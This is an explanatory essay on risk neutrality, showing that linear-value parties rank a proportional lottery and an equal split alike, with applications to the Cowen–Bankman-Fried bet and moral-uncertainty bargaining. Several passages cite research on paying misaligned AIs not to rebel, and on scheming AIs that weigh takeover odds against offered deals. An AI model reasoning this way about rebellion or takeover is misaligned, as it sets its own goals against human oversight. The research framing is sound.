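# Why risk-neutral value systems are indifferent between a proportional lottery and an equal split

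## The equality and its assumptions

A party is *risk-neutral* if it ranks gambles over resources by the average amount they deliver, regardless of how much the outcomes vary. The party can be a person, a firm, a government or a moral outlook with followers and a budget. Suppose two risk-neutral parties must decide who gets a stock of resources. They could hold a *proportional lottery*, in which each party's chance of taking everything equals the share it would get in a division, or agree on a *sure split*, which guarantees each a fixed share. If the parties are evenly matched, the lottery is a coin toss for everything and the split gives each party half, and a risk-neutral party values the two options equally.

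A party has *linear value* if value, for that party, rises in proportion to resources, so that half the resources are worth half as much as all of them. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives the examples of someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, and of someone who wants to own more galaxies for their own sake, like collector's items. Such people always want more, but linear returns don't make them prefer a lottery to a division. If they are risk-neutral, they value a 50% chance of getting everything the same as a guaranteed half.

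That claim is wrong. Linear returns, together with ranking by expected value, make the party indifferent, and a preference for the lottery needs some further ingredient. (Moorhouse and MacAskill do make a claim that sounds similar: they think mutual gains from trade especially unlikely when the prevailing views are linear in resources. But they are comparing a deal with each view's keeping its own resources, and no lottery comes into it.)

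### The proof

R denotes all the resources, and u(x) denotes the value a party places on holding quantity x. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory essay on attitudes to risk, describes such a function as giving "how good an outcome the agent could attain" with that quantity.

The proportional lottery gives the party R with chance p and nothing with chance 1 − p. Its expected value is the average of the two results, weighted by their chances:

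p·u(R) + (1 − p)·u(0)

The sure split gives the party pR for certain, so its value is simply u(pR).

Suppose first that u is a straight line, u(x) = ax + c. The lottery is then worth p(aR + c) + (1 − p)c = apR + c, which is u(pR), the value of the split. The two are equal for any p, whether the choice is between a 1 percent chance and a 1 percent share or between a coin toss and half.

Now the other direction. Suppose a party rates the two options alike for every p from 0 to 1. Any quantity x between nothing and everything equals pR for some p, namely x/R. Putting that into the equality gives

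u(x) = u(0) + (x/R)·(u(R) − u(0))

which is the equation of a straight line from one end of the range to the other. So a party that ranks gambles by expected value is indifferent at every p exactly when its value is a straight line in resources.

A tie at p = 0.5 does not prove that a party's value is linear, because the equality has to hold at every p. Suppose R = 1 and value follows the S-shaped curve u(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Half the resources and a half-chance of everything are both worth 0.5. But a quarter of the resources is worth only about 0.16, against 0.25 for a quarter-chance of everything, and three quarters of the resources is worth about 0.84, against 0.75 for a three-quarters chance. People's values could also produce a tie at 50 percent without being linear, if the guess in *All About Concave and Convex Agents* is at least partly right that human value bends upwards at first, then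 downwards, and straightens out only at the extremes.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, states the equality for two factions racing to control the future, with chances p and 1 − p of winning. For a risk-neutral faction, he writes, p times the utility of the winner's resources equals the utility of p times those resources. His formula has no second term because it assumes that ending up with nothing has zero value. He concludes that, for purposes of analysis, one can pretend the factions already control miniature futures, p and 1 − p times the size of the whole.

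*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a Forethought paper about paying AIs with unintended goals not to rebel, uses the same equality to work out how much humans would have to offer. Its example is an AI that wants paperclips, can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate, and puts its chance of a successful takeover at 50 percent. This AI values rebellion as much as secure control of half the universe. It would be indifferent to an offer of exactly half, so humans would have to offer more than that to make it prefer cooperation.

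### When the line bends

*Concave value* rises more and more slowly as resources grow (diminishing returns), while *convex value* rises faster and faster. Either one breaks the tie between the lottery and the split, as a graph of u shows. A straight chord joins the two ends of the curve, which are the value of nothing and the value of everything. The lottery's value is the height of the chord at pR, because it is a weighted average of the values at the two ends. The split's value is the height of the curve at pR. A concave curve lies above its chord, so the split is worth more, while a convex curve lies below, so the lottery is worth more. If value is linear, the curve and the chord are the same line, so the two options are worth the same.

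This is a case of *Jensen's inequality*. The average of a function's values is never more than the function's value at the average input if the function is concave, and never less if it is convex. The two are equal if the function is a straight line.

The table shows this calculation for a coin toss, with p = 0.5 and R = 1. The last column gives the lottery's *sure equivalent*, the certain share that the party values exactly as much as the lottery.

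| Value of a share x | Half-chance of everything | Half for certain | Sure equivalent of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of x (concave) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| x (linear) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x squared (convex) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The lottery scores 0.50 in every row because all three curves assign the same value to getting nothing and the same value to getting everything. They assign different values to getting half. The square-root party would accept any share above a quarter of the resources instead of the coin toss, while the squaring party would need more than about 71 percent.

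Sure equivalents also help explain individual choices. Forethought describes a risk-averse AI as one that would take $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. A linear party takes the gamble because its sure equivalent is $50. For a party with square-root value, counting only the money at stake, the sure equivalent is $25, so it takes the $40.

Groups can have these attitudes too. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes a hypothetical society of convex people who pool all their money and hold a draw to choose one person to receive it. Concave people would refuse to join. Linear people with equal stakes would be indifferent, so a benefit as small as a free lunch could persuade them either way.

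Whether a utility function is approximately linear can depend on the range of stakes. One of the functions that Forethought works through is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.000001w), where w is wealth in dollars. A party with this function is approximately indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a half-chance of $2,001, so the function is close to linear at that scale. But it never rises above 1, so a party starting with nothing would accept about $693,000 for certain in place of a half-chance of unlimited wealth. A party that is nearly risk-neutral about small bets may therefore be far from risk-neutral when everything is at stake.

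### Two separate premises

The proof assumes that each further unit of resources adds as much value as the last, and that the party ranks gambles by expected value. The term "linear returns" refers only to the first assumption, and a party can satisfy one without the other.

Saving lives illustrates the difference well, since many people would say that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one. *On expected utility, part 2* gives the example of someone who is always indifferent between saving x lives and a coin flip between saving 2x lives and saving no one. If this person starts with one life saved for certain and applies the rule seven times, they must be indifferent between saving that one life and a 1-in-128 chance, about 0.8 percent, of saving 128 people. A 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people offers more lives at better odds, so they must prefer it to saving one person for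 sure. Many people who count every life equally will balk at some step in this chain because they resist the second premise.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers someone for whom each extra unit of a good, such as a year of healthy life, adds the same amount of utility. This person can have 30 units for certain, or a gamble with a 50 percent chance of 100 units and a 50 percent chance of none. The gamble has an expected utility of 50, compared with 30 for the certain option. Pettigrew expects that most people will still judge it permissible to take the 30, and he argues for decision theories that respect this judgement.

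The philosopher Lara Buchak developed one such theory, in which a party applies a "risk function" to the chance of a better outcome before multiplying by the value. If the function squares the chance, 50 percent counts as 25 percent, and Pettigrew's gamble is worth 25 units, less than the 30 on offer. Such a party would take a sure split over a proportional lottery at any odds short of certainty, even though its value is linear.

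Dropping the second premise can also favour the lottery. Under John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, from the 1940s, a chance x of a good is worth x times the value of the good. Bradley (2014), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, disputes this. His example is a mountain climber who wants some risk of death or injury, because without it the climb would require no courage, but not so much that climbing becomes foolish. The value she places on a chance of injury is therefore not proportional to the chance. More generally, Bradley argues that people very often, and permissibly, value an increase in their chance of a good more when the chance is low than when it is high. Such a person values a half-chance of a good at more than half the good's value. If their value is also linear in resources, they prefer a half-chance of everything to half of everything. Bradley allows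 this combination because he holds that attitudes to goods and attitudes to chances of those goods are logically independent.

So a party with linear value can prefer the lottery, but only because of how it values chances. Pettigrew's cautious chooser, who prefers the split, can also have linear value.

Risk neutrality about utility is also easily confused with risk neutrality about resources. Every party that maximises expected utility is, by definition, neutral towards gambles in its own utility. *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* reports the complaint of Buchak and others that expected utility theory in effect treats agents as if they were risk-neutral. That is true of utility, but whether an agent will gamble with resources depends on how its utility varies with them. The square-root party in the table maximises expected utility, yet it prefers half the resources for certain to a coin toss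 for all of them. It is indifferent between the toss and a quarter of the resources for certain, because a quarter gives it half the utility of everything.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern define utility through lotteries. They assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which the party would be indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. For the square-root party, half the resources have a utility of 0.71 because it is indifferent between having them for certain and a 71 percent chance of having everything.

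If utility is defined this way, linear utility is the same thing as indifference to proportional lotteries, and the proof above only spells out a definition. The result is more substantive when value is measured independently of preferences over gambles, for example in lives saved or years of bliss. Ranking gambles by the expected amount of that quantity is then a further commitment, which Pettigrew's chooser does not accept.

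### Two changes that leave the tie standing

Grant both premises, and the tie turns out to be quite hard to disturb.

The lottery can divide the resources into N equal parcels and assign each by a separate fair coin toss, rather than awarding everything on one toss. Each party's average share is still 1/2, and the standard deviation of its share is 1/(2√N). That is 0.5 with one parcel, 0.05 with 100, and 0.005 with 10,000. As N increases, the lottery gradually approaches an equal split.

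A convex party prefers fewer parcels. If its value is the square of its share, its expected value with N parcels is 1/4 + 1/(4N), which falls from 0.50 with one parcel to about 0.31 with four and approaches 0.25 as N grows. The square-root party's expected value rises from 0.50 with one parcel to about 0.67 with four and approaches 0.71. The linear party's expected value stays at 0.50 throughout, whether or not the tosses are independent. If one coin decided all the parcels, the spread would return to that of a single toss, but the average share would stay the same.

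The other change makes the party hostile. One might expect a party that hates to see its rival hold anything to find half-and-half distasteful and to prefer a gamble that could leave the rival with nothing. Let x be the party's own share and 1 − x its rival's, and let the party's value be

a·x − b·(1 − x)

where a is the weight on its own holdings and b the weight on its dislike of the rival's. Multiplied out, this is (a + b)·x − b, another straight line in x. Take a = 2 and b = 1. Winning everything is then worth 2 and losing everything is worth −1, so a coin toss has an expected value of 0.5. An equal split gives 1 from the party's own half and takes away 0.5 for the rival's half, which is 0.5 again.

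The indifference remains as spite, b, increases. A larger b widens the gap between winning and losing the toss, but it makes the toss and the split less attractive by the same amount. In the toss, the rival is as likely to get everything as nothing.

This argument also applies to a party that cares about its rival's holdings, provided each unit the rival holds matters equally. It applies to caring about the margin between the two as well, since x − (1 − x) is linear in x. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention someone who wants more galactic-scale art installations than a cosmic rival has. If this person values each additional installation in their lead equally, their value is linear and they remain indifferent. If they care only about being ahead, their value jumps at the point of equality and is not linear, because they value winning itself.

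### What indifference means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines a utility function as one that assigns each consequence a number, so that the individual prefers consequences with higher numbers and is indifferent between those with the same number. Expected-utility maximisers compare gambles by their average utility. For the linear party, the lottery and the equal split have the same average, so it is indifferent between them.

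A linear party that is indifferent between the lottery and the split may still care a great deal about what happens. It will be delighted if it wins the toss and will wish it had taken the split if it loses. It also clearly prefers 50 percent of the resources to 49 percent. Indifference also differs from being unable to compare the two options. Someone who cannot decide between two careers may remain just as undecided after one of them offers an extra dollar a year, but any small improvement to one option decides the linear party's choice. If its guaranteed share rises from 50 percent to 50.01 percent, it takes the split. If its chance of winning rises by the same amount instead, it takes the lottery.

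This indifference makes a party easy to bargain with. Tomasik compares the situation to insurance, where a company is not risk-averse about profits or losses of a few million dollars but its customers are, so they pay it to take over their risks and both sides benefit. Similarly, a linear party facing a concave rival has no reason of its own to insist on a lottery, and the rival could win its agreement to a split with a very small concession.

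Because the two options have equal expected value, even a slight additional consideration can decide between them. The odds of winning may be a little better or worse than the share on offer, or value may not be linear in resources. Winning may also have value in itself, dividing the resources may destroy some of their value, or holding the gamble may cause losses.

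## A double-or-nothing bet at 51 percent

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed that November and said he was making money in order to give most of it away. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Bankman-Fried agrees that he is a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest possible total welfare, and says he feels "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about total welfare. Cowen then proposes a game with a 51 percent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. He asks whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

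Bankman-Fried never explicitly accepts the bet. He first asks whether the two Earths are in universes that don't interact, because in a shared universe people might eventually have colonised the second Earth anyway. Cowen tells him to hold all that constant. Bankman-Fried objects that nobody could know the offer was real, then says to "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen treats this as acceptance, and Bankman-Fried doesn't correct him.

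The caveat could reverse the answer. Playing gives an average of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, 2 percent more than the present Earth. Suppose there were a 3 percent chance that people would otherwise have settled a second planet and made it worth as much as the first. Declining would then be worth an average of 1.03 Earths, so a linear party should decline. Someone who thinks that exact copies of existing lives add little value should decline too. Cowen first asked about welfare, but his game is about Earths, so it tests risk neutrality about welfare only if two Earths hold twice the welfare of one.

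### The price of a risk

Cowen's game resembles the choice between a lottery and an equal split, with two Earths as the total. A player can keep the present Earth, which is half the total, or risk it for a chance at both. If the chance of winning were 50 percent, the game would be a proportional lottery and a linear party would be indifferent. The party would play at 51 percent and refuse at 49 percent, where the average outcome falls to 0.98 Earths.

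Other parties have different thresholds. If having nothing is worth zero, a party accepts the bet when its chance of winning exceeds the value of one Earth divided by the value of two. This threshold is 1/√2, or about 71 percent, for the square-root party, and 25 percent for a party whose value is the square of the number of Earths.

The table also gives each party's *risk premium* for the 51 percent game, which is the average amount the gamble delivers minus its sure equivalent. Amounts are in Earths.

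| Value of x Earths | Break-even chance | Sure equivalent at 51 percent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of x (concave) | 71% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| x (linear) | 50% | 1.02 | 0 |
| x squared (convex) | 25% | 1.43 | −0.41 |

A positive premium is the compensation a party wants, beyond fair odds, for bearing risk. The square-root party wants a large premium, while the linear party wants none and so accepts any bet with an edge. The convex party has a negative premium, which means it would accept a lower average amount to gamble.

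Insurance is a more familiar example of the same difference. *Risk and uncertainty exercises* describes an owner whose $1,000,000 house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down, and an insurer who offers full cover for $1,100. The average loss without cover is $1,000. An owner with linear value declines the policy because it costs $100 more than it returns on average. An owner with square-root value and no other wealth would pay up to $1,999, so they buy the policy.

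The insurer ends up holding a gamble at favourable odds. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a similar hypothetical deal, in which more risk-tolerant people insure the wealth of more risk-averse people before an intelligence explosion. The insurers can dislike risk too, as long as they dislike it less than the people they insure.

A party with linear value also won't accept a much smaller prize for slightly better odds. In its paper on risk-averse AIs, Forethought compares a rebellion that has a 50 percent chance of winning enormous resources with a promised payment that the AI thinks humans have a 51 percent chance of honouring. One very risk-averse AI would cooperate for a payment of about $394. An AI with linear value would require more than 98 percent of what a successful rebellion would bring, because 0.51 × 0.98 is slightly less than 0.50.

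These comparisons all measure the prize in resources, such as Earths or dollars. If the prize is instead twice the *value*, the tie at 50 percent can be true by definition, as it is with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum post presenting the essay that precedes *Convergence and Compromise*, calls one future twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and extinction is as good as getting the lesser future for certain. By that measure, the square-root party would not consider two Earths twice as good as one.

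### Fair odds

A gamble is fair if its average gain is zero. *A Problem in Making Resources Last* uses this definition in a model of someone who uses up a stock at a constant rate and occasionally gambles part of it to gain more. As long as the possible winnings have some limit, fair gambles don't change the average date at which the stock runs out, only how widely the possible dates vary. Someone who values every extra day equally is therefore indifferent to taking them.

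A proportional lottery is fair by construction, so if the parties agree on the odds, neither gains anything on average by choosing it over a division. Bankman-Fried's reason for playing was the extra 0.02 of an Earth, which a proportional lottery doesn't provide. If Cowen had offered a guaranteed 1.02 Earths as the alternative to his game, a linear party would no longer have had any reason to play, because 1.02 Earths is 51 percent of two Earths and so equals the average payoff from a 51 percent chance of both.

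Other illustrations of linear value also rely on favourable odds, sometimes heavily. In one, someone with linear value prefers a 0.001 percent chance of colonising the universe to the certainty of colonising a thousand galaxies. A 0.001 percent chance is 1 in 100,000, so the gamble would be fair if the universe held 100 million galaxies. If it held 10 billion, the gamble would yield 100,000 galaxies on average, a hundred times the certain alternative. With 10 billion galaxies, a proportional lottery would offer a 1 in 10 million chance of colonising them all, and the same person would be indifferent between that and the certain thousand.

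Another example is a choice between a good future for certain and a 10 percent chance of a similar future twenty times the size, with extinction otherwise. On average, the gamble yields twice as much as the certain option. Many people would still turn it down, which suggests that they are not linear and risk-neutral about futures of that size. A linear party would accept, but that is not evidence that it would take the gamble at fair odds, where the larger future would be only ten times the size.

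### Playing again

Cowen then asked what chance there was that anything would be left if Bankman-Fried kept playing. He compared repeated play to the St. Petersburg paradox, which concerns a coin game with infinite expected winnings that hardly anyone would pay much to enter. Bankman-Fried answered that repeated play might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

After ten rounds at 51 percent, the expected amount is 1.02 to the tenth power, or about 1.22 Earths. The chance of winning all ten rounds is 0.51 to the tenth power, about 0.12 percent, or 1 in 840. Winning every round yields 1,024 Earths, and any loss leaves nothing. So the linear party accepts a nearly 99.9 percent chance of losing everything for an expected gain of 22 percent.

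At 50 percent, the chance of surviving ten rounds is hardly different, at about 0.10 percent. But the expected amount stays at one Earth however many rounds the party plays, so a linear party has no reason to play even the first. Ten fair rounds are equivalent to a proportional lottery that offers a 1-in-1,024 chance of 1,024 Earths in place of one Earth for certain. At 51 percent, a linear party keeps playing because each round raises the expected amount by 2 percent.

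Even a strongly risk-averse party can face near-certain ruin if it keeps accepting bets at odds it finds attractive. The square-root party's threshold is 71 percent no matter how many Earths it already has, so at 72 percent it accepts every round. Its chance of having anything left is under 4 percent after ten rounds and less than one in ten million after fifty.

Under Forethought's function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.000001w), which is almost linear for small sums, a party would stake its whole wealth at 51 percent as long as that wealth was below about $40,000. Above that, the party stops because another doubling adds too little value to justify the risk. A party with linear value never reaches such a point, because one more round always raises the expected amount. But if it never stops, it will eventually lose everything with probability 1. Bankman-Fried's answer therefore works for any fixed number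 of rounds, but not for endless play. He adds that expected-value reasoning gets into trouble with infinities.

Cowen's game is all or nothing, but most gamblers can choose how much to stake. The *Kelly criterion* is a rule for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a double-or-nothing bet at 51 percent, the Kelly stake is 2 percent of one's wealth, whereas a linear party, which cares only about the expected amount, stakes everything. One commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* says that repeated play gives even a linear party a reason to follow the Kelly rule, while another calls the question an open research problem. The question doesn't arise at fair odds, because the Kelly stake is zero and the linear party doesn't care how much it stakes.

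### Mistaking willingness for a taste

A linear party will risk everything on a coin toss whenever the odds are even slightly favourable. This does not mean that it would rather toss a fair coin for everything than share equally, as a convex party would.

Linear and convex parties are often hard to tell apart by their behaviour, because few people bother with gambles that offer no edge. Both take favourable gambles, including many that a cautious party turns down, and their results are similarly scattered. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the richest people would eventually all be utilitarian philanthropists, since such philanthropists are risk-neutral. Bankman-Fried replied that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented among the most successful and "maybe least successful". An observer who saw only those fortunes and bankruptcies could reasonably conclude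 that these people love risk.

Rob Wiblin interviewed Bankman-Fried for 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, and described a gamble of $10 billion on equal chances of $20 billion and nothing. He said this would be madness for an individual, but for an altruist "maybe that's an even bet", meaning that gambling the money may be exactly as good as keeping it. A few minutes later he called Bankman-Fried "pretty risk loving as an investor and a businessperson". That phrase is ambiguous. In ordinary speech it may mean only that someone takes big risks, and Wiblin had already said that altruists should be roughly risk-neutral. In the technical sense, a risk-loving person would accept the gamble even at somewhat worse than even odds.

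In the same interview, Bankman-Fried says that when he founded FTX, he gave it a 20 percent chance of any success and was the most optimistic person at the company. But the biggest platforms were making a few billion dollars a year, and a fifth of that came to perhaps $400 million. He lowered this to something like $100 million a year, since success might not mean becoming the biggest, and still thought the venture was good in expectation. He accepted an 80 percent chance of failure because of the size of the average payoff. If a buyer had offered him the same average payoff for certain, linear returns alone would have given him no reason to prefer building the exchange.

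Convex and linear agents respond differently to a bet at fair odds. One commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests that two agents with exponential (and so convex) value could "trade" by flipping a coin weighted by their relative power, with the loser handing over everything. Both would welcome this proportional lottery, while two linear agents would gain nothing from it. The difference is greater at slightly worse odds, where convex agents would keep playing and linear agents would stop.

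Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* warns that powerful AIs with scope-sensitive preferences, meaning that they keep caring about larger and larger amounts, will ignore an offered deal and try to take over. Those preferences alone would not be enough to explain the refusal, but these AIs are also powerful, which improves their odds. If failure leaves it with nothing, a linear AI with a 95 percent chance of taking over would turn down any share below 95 percent, but it would accept 6 percent if its chance were only 5 percent.

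## A charitable budget divided between two moral theories

When a donor is unsure which of two moral theories is true, and each favours a different cause, some philosophers treat her choice as a negotiation between the theories. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a donor called J, who works in investment banking so she can give away most of her earnings. She has 60 percent credence (degree of belief) in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of her money, and 40 percent in one on which the best use is helping future generations by fighting climate change. Each theory ranks the other's cause second. J knows exactly what her donations would achieve, so she is uncertain only about morality.

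Lloyd supposes that, under each theory, a dollar for its own cause does five times as much good as a dollar for the other. If h percent of the money goes to health and the rest to future generations, the value of the split is 5h + (100 − h) = 100 + 4h under the health theory and h + 5(100 − h) = 500 − 4h under the future theory. Both values are linear in h.

J could split the money 60/40 between health and future generations, or she could hold a proportional lottery, with a 60 percent chance that everything goes to health and a 40 percent chance that it all goes to future generations. The lottery is worth 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 100 = 340 on the health theory and 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 500 = 260 on the future theory. The sure split, with h = 60, is also worth 340 on the health theory and 260 on the future theory.

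| What J does | Value on the health theory | Value on the future theory | Average weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to health | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| Everything to future generations | 100 | 500 | 260 |
| Sure 60/40 split | 340 | 260 | 308 |
| 60/40 draw for everything | 340 | 260 | 308 |

The most popular approach to moral uncertainty, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, ranks options by the last column, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it. This approach needs both theories' numbers to be on a common scale, which Lloyd doubts is possible. If they are, the average is 260 + 0.8h, so J should give everything to health. The approach is indifferent between the split and the draw, but recommends neither.

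Lloyd thinks J should give 60 percent to health and 40 percent to future generations. He stipulates that neither theory is risk-loving, so on each theory a sure donation is at least as good as a lottery with the same average. Linear theories only just meet this condition, while convex ones, which would favour the lottery, fail it.

### Bargaining over the budget

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model a person's moral theories as players in a bargaining game. The bargaining is a metaphor, but it is easier to follow if one imagines a representative for each theory, who wants whatever is best according to that theory. The representatives can choose any available option or any lottery over the options, so in J's case they can agree on a lottery or a sure division.

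To predict the agreement, the model uses a weighted version of a formula that John Nash proposed in 1950. The *asymmetric Nash solution* is the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − p)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's expected values on the two theories, and p and 1 − p are the person's credences in them. The theories assign values d₁ and d₂ to the *disagreement point*, the outcome if the representatives fail to agree. Each bracket is therefore a theory's gain over that outcome, and a higher credence in the theory gives its gain more weight.

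Nash's original formula has no exponents. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the four conditions that single it out:

- Rescaling either party's values makes no difference.
- No available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

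Unequal exponents violate the third condition. The first condition lets the method work without a common scale for the two theories. Multiplying the gains also favours balance. With equal weights, gains of 4 and 4 rank above gains of 2 and 6, because their product is 16 rather than 12.

When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what would happen if talks broke down. There is no such fact for moral theories, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible disagreement points. The "anti-utopia point" gives each theory the lowest value it could get from any available option. *Random dictatorship* picks one theory by lottery to decide everything, with each theory's chance equal to the person's credence in it. A third possibility is an outcome fixed from outside, such as doing nothing.

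Their Proposition 1 covers the case of two theories and two basic options, where each theory prefers a different option and the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point. In this case, the asymmetric Nash solution gives each theory the same value as random dictatorship would.

The proof takes only a little calculus. Let q be the probability of the first theory's favourite option. Compared with its worst outcome, the first theory gains q times some constant A, and the second gains 1 − q times some constant B. The logarithm of the Nash product is then

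p·log q + (1 − p)·log(1 − q) + a constant

Its slope is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and negative when q is above p. The product therefore peaks at q = p. A and B appear only in the constant, so how much each theory has at stake doesn't affect where the peak is.

J can divide her budget in many ways, but with linear values each sure division is worth the same as some lottery over the two extremes. The anti-utopia point gives each theory 100, and the gains above it are 4h and 400 − 4h. If these gains are raised to the powers 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, their product is highest at h = 60. This would still be true if the future theory rated its own cause a thousand times as effective as the other.

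The formula selects a pair of expected values, 340 and 260, and any way of spending the money that yields this pair is a solution. Solutions include the sure split, the draw, and a coin toss between giving health 50 percent of the money and giving it 70 percent.

### Nothing to gain over the draw

In J's case, the two theories' values always add up to 600, because moving one percent of the budget to health adds 4 on one theory and removes 4 on the other. The *frontier*, the graph of the best attainable combinations of the two values, is therefore a straight line. Random dictatorship lies on this line, at 340 and 260. Any sure division that is better than random dictatorship on one theory is worse on the other by the same amount.

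If random dictatorship is the disagreement point, the representatives cannot gain by bargaining. The health representative refuses anything worth less than 340, and the future representative refuses anything worth less than 260, so they can agree only on options that give health an average of 60 percent of the budget. They could replace the draw with the sure split, but neither would gain from the change.

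The 60/40 answer changes with the disagreement point. Suppose the disagreement point is that J gives nothing, and that both theories value this at zero. The gains are then 100 + 4h and 500 − 4h, and the Nash product peaks at h = 65. The health theory does better because it has the higher credence and because each theory's gain now includes the benefit it assigns to the other's cause. On both theories, a sure 65 percent for health is still as good as a 65 percent chance that health gets everything.

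Even if every value is linear, the frontier can bend when the donor has another option or another decision to make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has equal credence in two theories. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on reducing extinction risk or on helping homeless people. Under one theory, how she spends the money matters most, while under the other, not killing does. If she treats the choices separately, she tosses a fair coin for each under the Nash approach, which is worth 0 on average on both theories. If she treats them as a single choice, she can let the two die and spend the money on reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both.

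Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the approach, since its advice depends on how much of her life Jenny considers at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that her options are whatever plans she can decide on now. She can easily settle both questions together, so she should take the compromise. The tie therefore depends on Lloyd's simplifying assumption that Jenny's two theories disagree only about the charity.

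### Would a donor accept the draw?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar donor, James, who is torn between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. He knows what his money would do but is very unsure how to weigh the two kinds of good against each other. They say many people in his position feel a strong pull towards dividing the money rather than giving it all to one cause. Maximising expected choiceworthiness cannot explain this if the values are linear, because it then recommends giving everything to one cause unless the two tie, in which case it rates every division equally.

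The Nash approach recommends splitting the budget, which seems to count in its favour, but it must also treat a weighted lottery for the whole budget as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this indifference "at best dubious", because they doubt that people who want to split would generally be just as happy with a lottery. They suggest that the values in such cases may not really be linear, or that splitting may be no better than giving everything to one cause, whatever people's intuitions.

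Lloyd notes in a footnote that if both theories are linear and random dictatorship is the disagreement point, every lottery that gives health an average of 60 percent is as appropriate as the sure split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this implausible, but Lloyd is "not so sure" that he does.

Neither side cites a survey of donors, so their disagreement is about what seems plausible. The indifference is hard to avoid. If J prefers the split although both theories rate the two options equally, her preference must come from something that neither theory contains, so an approach that uses only the theories' expected values can't account for it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness can't either, since it gives both options a score of 308. It avoids the problem only because it recommends giving everything to health instead.

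Greaves and Cotton-Barratt trace the problem to the way the Nash formula handles risk. Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithm of each theory's *expected* gain. Because the logarithm is concave, the formula penalises options that do very badly on one of the theories. But it applies the logarithm only after averaging over the results of any draw, so a gamble that might leave a theory with nothing ranks no lower than a guaranteed share with the same average. Oddly, an act can therefore count as safe even when, on every theory, it will turn out either extremely well or extremely badly.

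Concave value is one possible reason J might still want to split. The first donations to a charity often achieve more than later ones, and a very large budget could run into diminishing returns at both charities. The split would then be better on both theories, and there would be no tie. But most gifts are tiny compared with a cause's total funding, so their returns are close to linear, and concave value would not explain why someone wants to split a $100 donation.

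It is less clear whether the draw is fair. It gives each theory a chance that matches J's credence in it, and Lloyd himself uses draws to choose between indivisible options, where he says a theory is entitled to a "fair chance" rather than a fair share. But a single draw leaves one group of people the donor could help with nothing, and she may feel that both groups deserve something. That would be a separate moral consideration, which neither theory includes as Lloyd describes them.

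Alternatively, J may be averse to risk. Suppose she cares about what share of her money goes to the cause that the true theory favours. With a 60/40 split, that share is 60 percent if the health theory is true and 40 percent otherwise, which averages to 52 percent. The draw has a 52 percent chance of sending all of the money to that cause and a 48 percent chance of sending none. The averages are the same, but the draw is far riskier, so a risk-averse donor would prefer the split.

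A risk-averse donor wouldn't necessarily choose the 60/40 split, though. The safest choice is to give half to each cause, since half the money is then well spent whichever theory is true. A donor who ignores risk gives everything to health, and a donor between these extremes could choose any share for health from 50 to 100 percent. She would choose exactly 60 if she valued the logarithm of the share that is well spent. The Nash formula also uses the logarithm, but applies it to the expected result instead of the final one. She would prefer the split to the lottery, because she finds the lottery's 48 percent chance of spending nothing well intolerable.

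The intuition in favour of splitting may also come from habit. Lloyd reports that investors often divide their savings evenly among whatever funds they are offered. People offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their money in bonds, while otherwise similar people offered the reverse put four fifths in stocks. Lloyd agrees that this looks irrational, but says his intuition in favour of J's split stands up to reflection much better than any similar intuition about investments. That gives him some reason to trust it, but it gives little reason to a reader who doesn't share it.

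Another defence of the draw relies on there being many donors. If thousands of people with equal budgets each held J's draw independently, the total would almost certainly divide close to 60/40, just as a lottery over many small parcels comes close to a division. So if society should split its giving, it would hardly matter whether each donor splits or draws. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this argument but set it aside, because they would rather settle how one person should handle moral uncertainty before asking which rule works well when many people follow it.

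### One cautious theory

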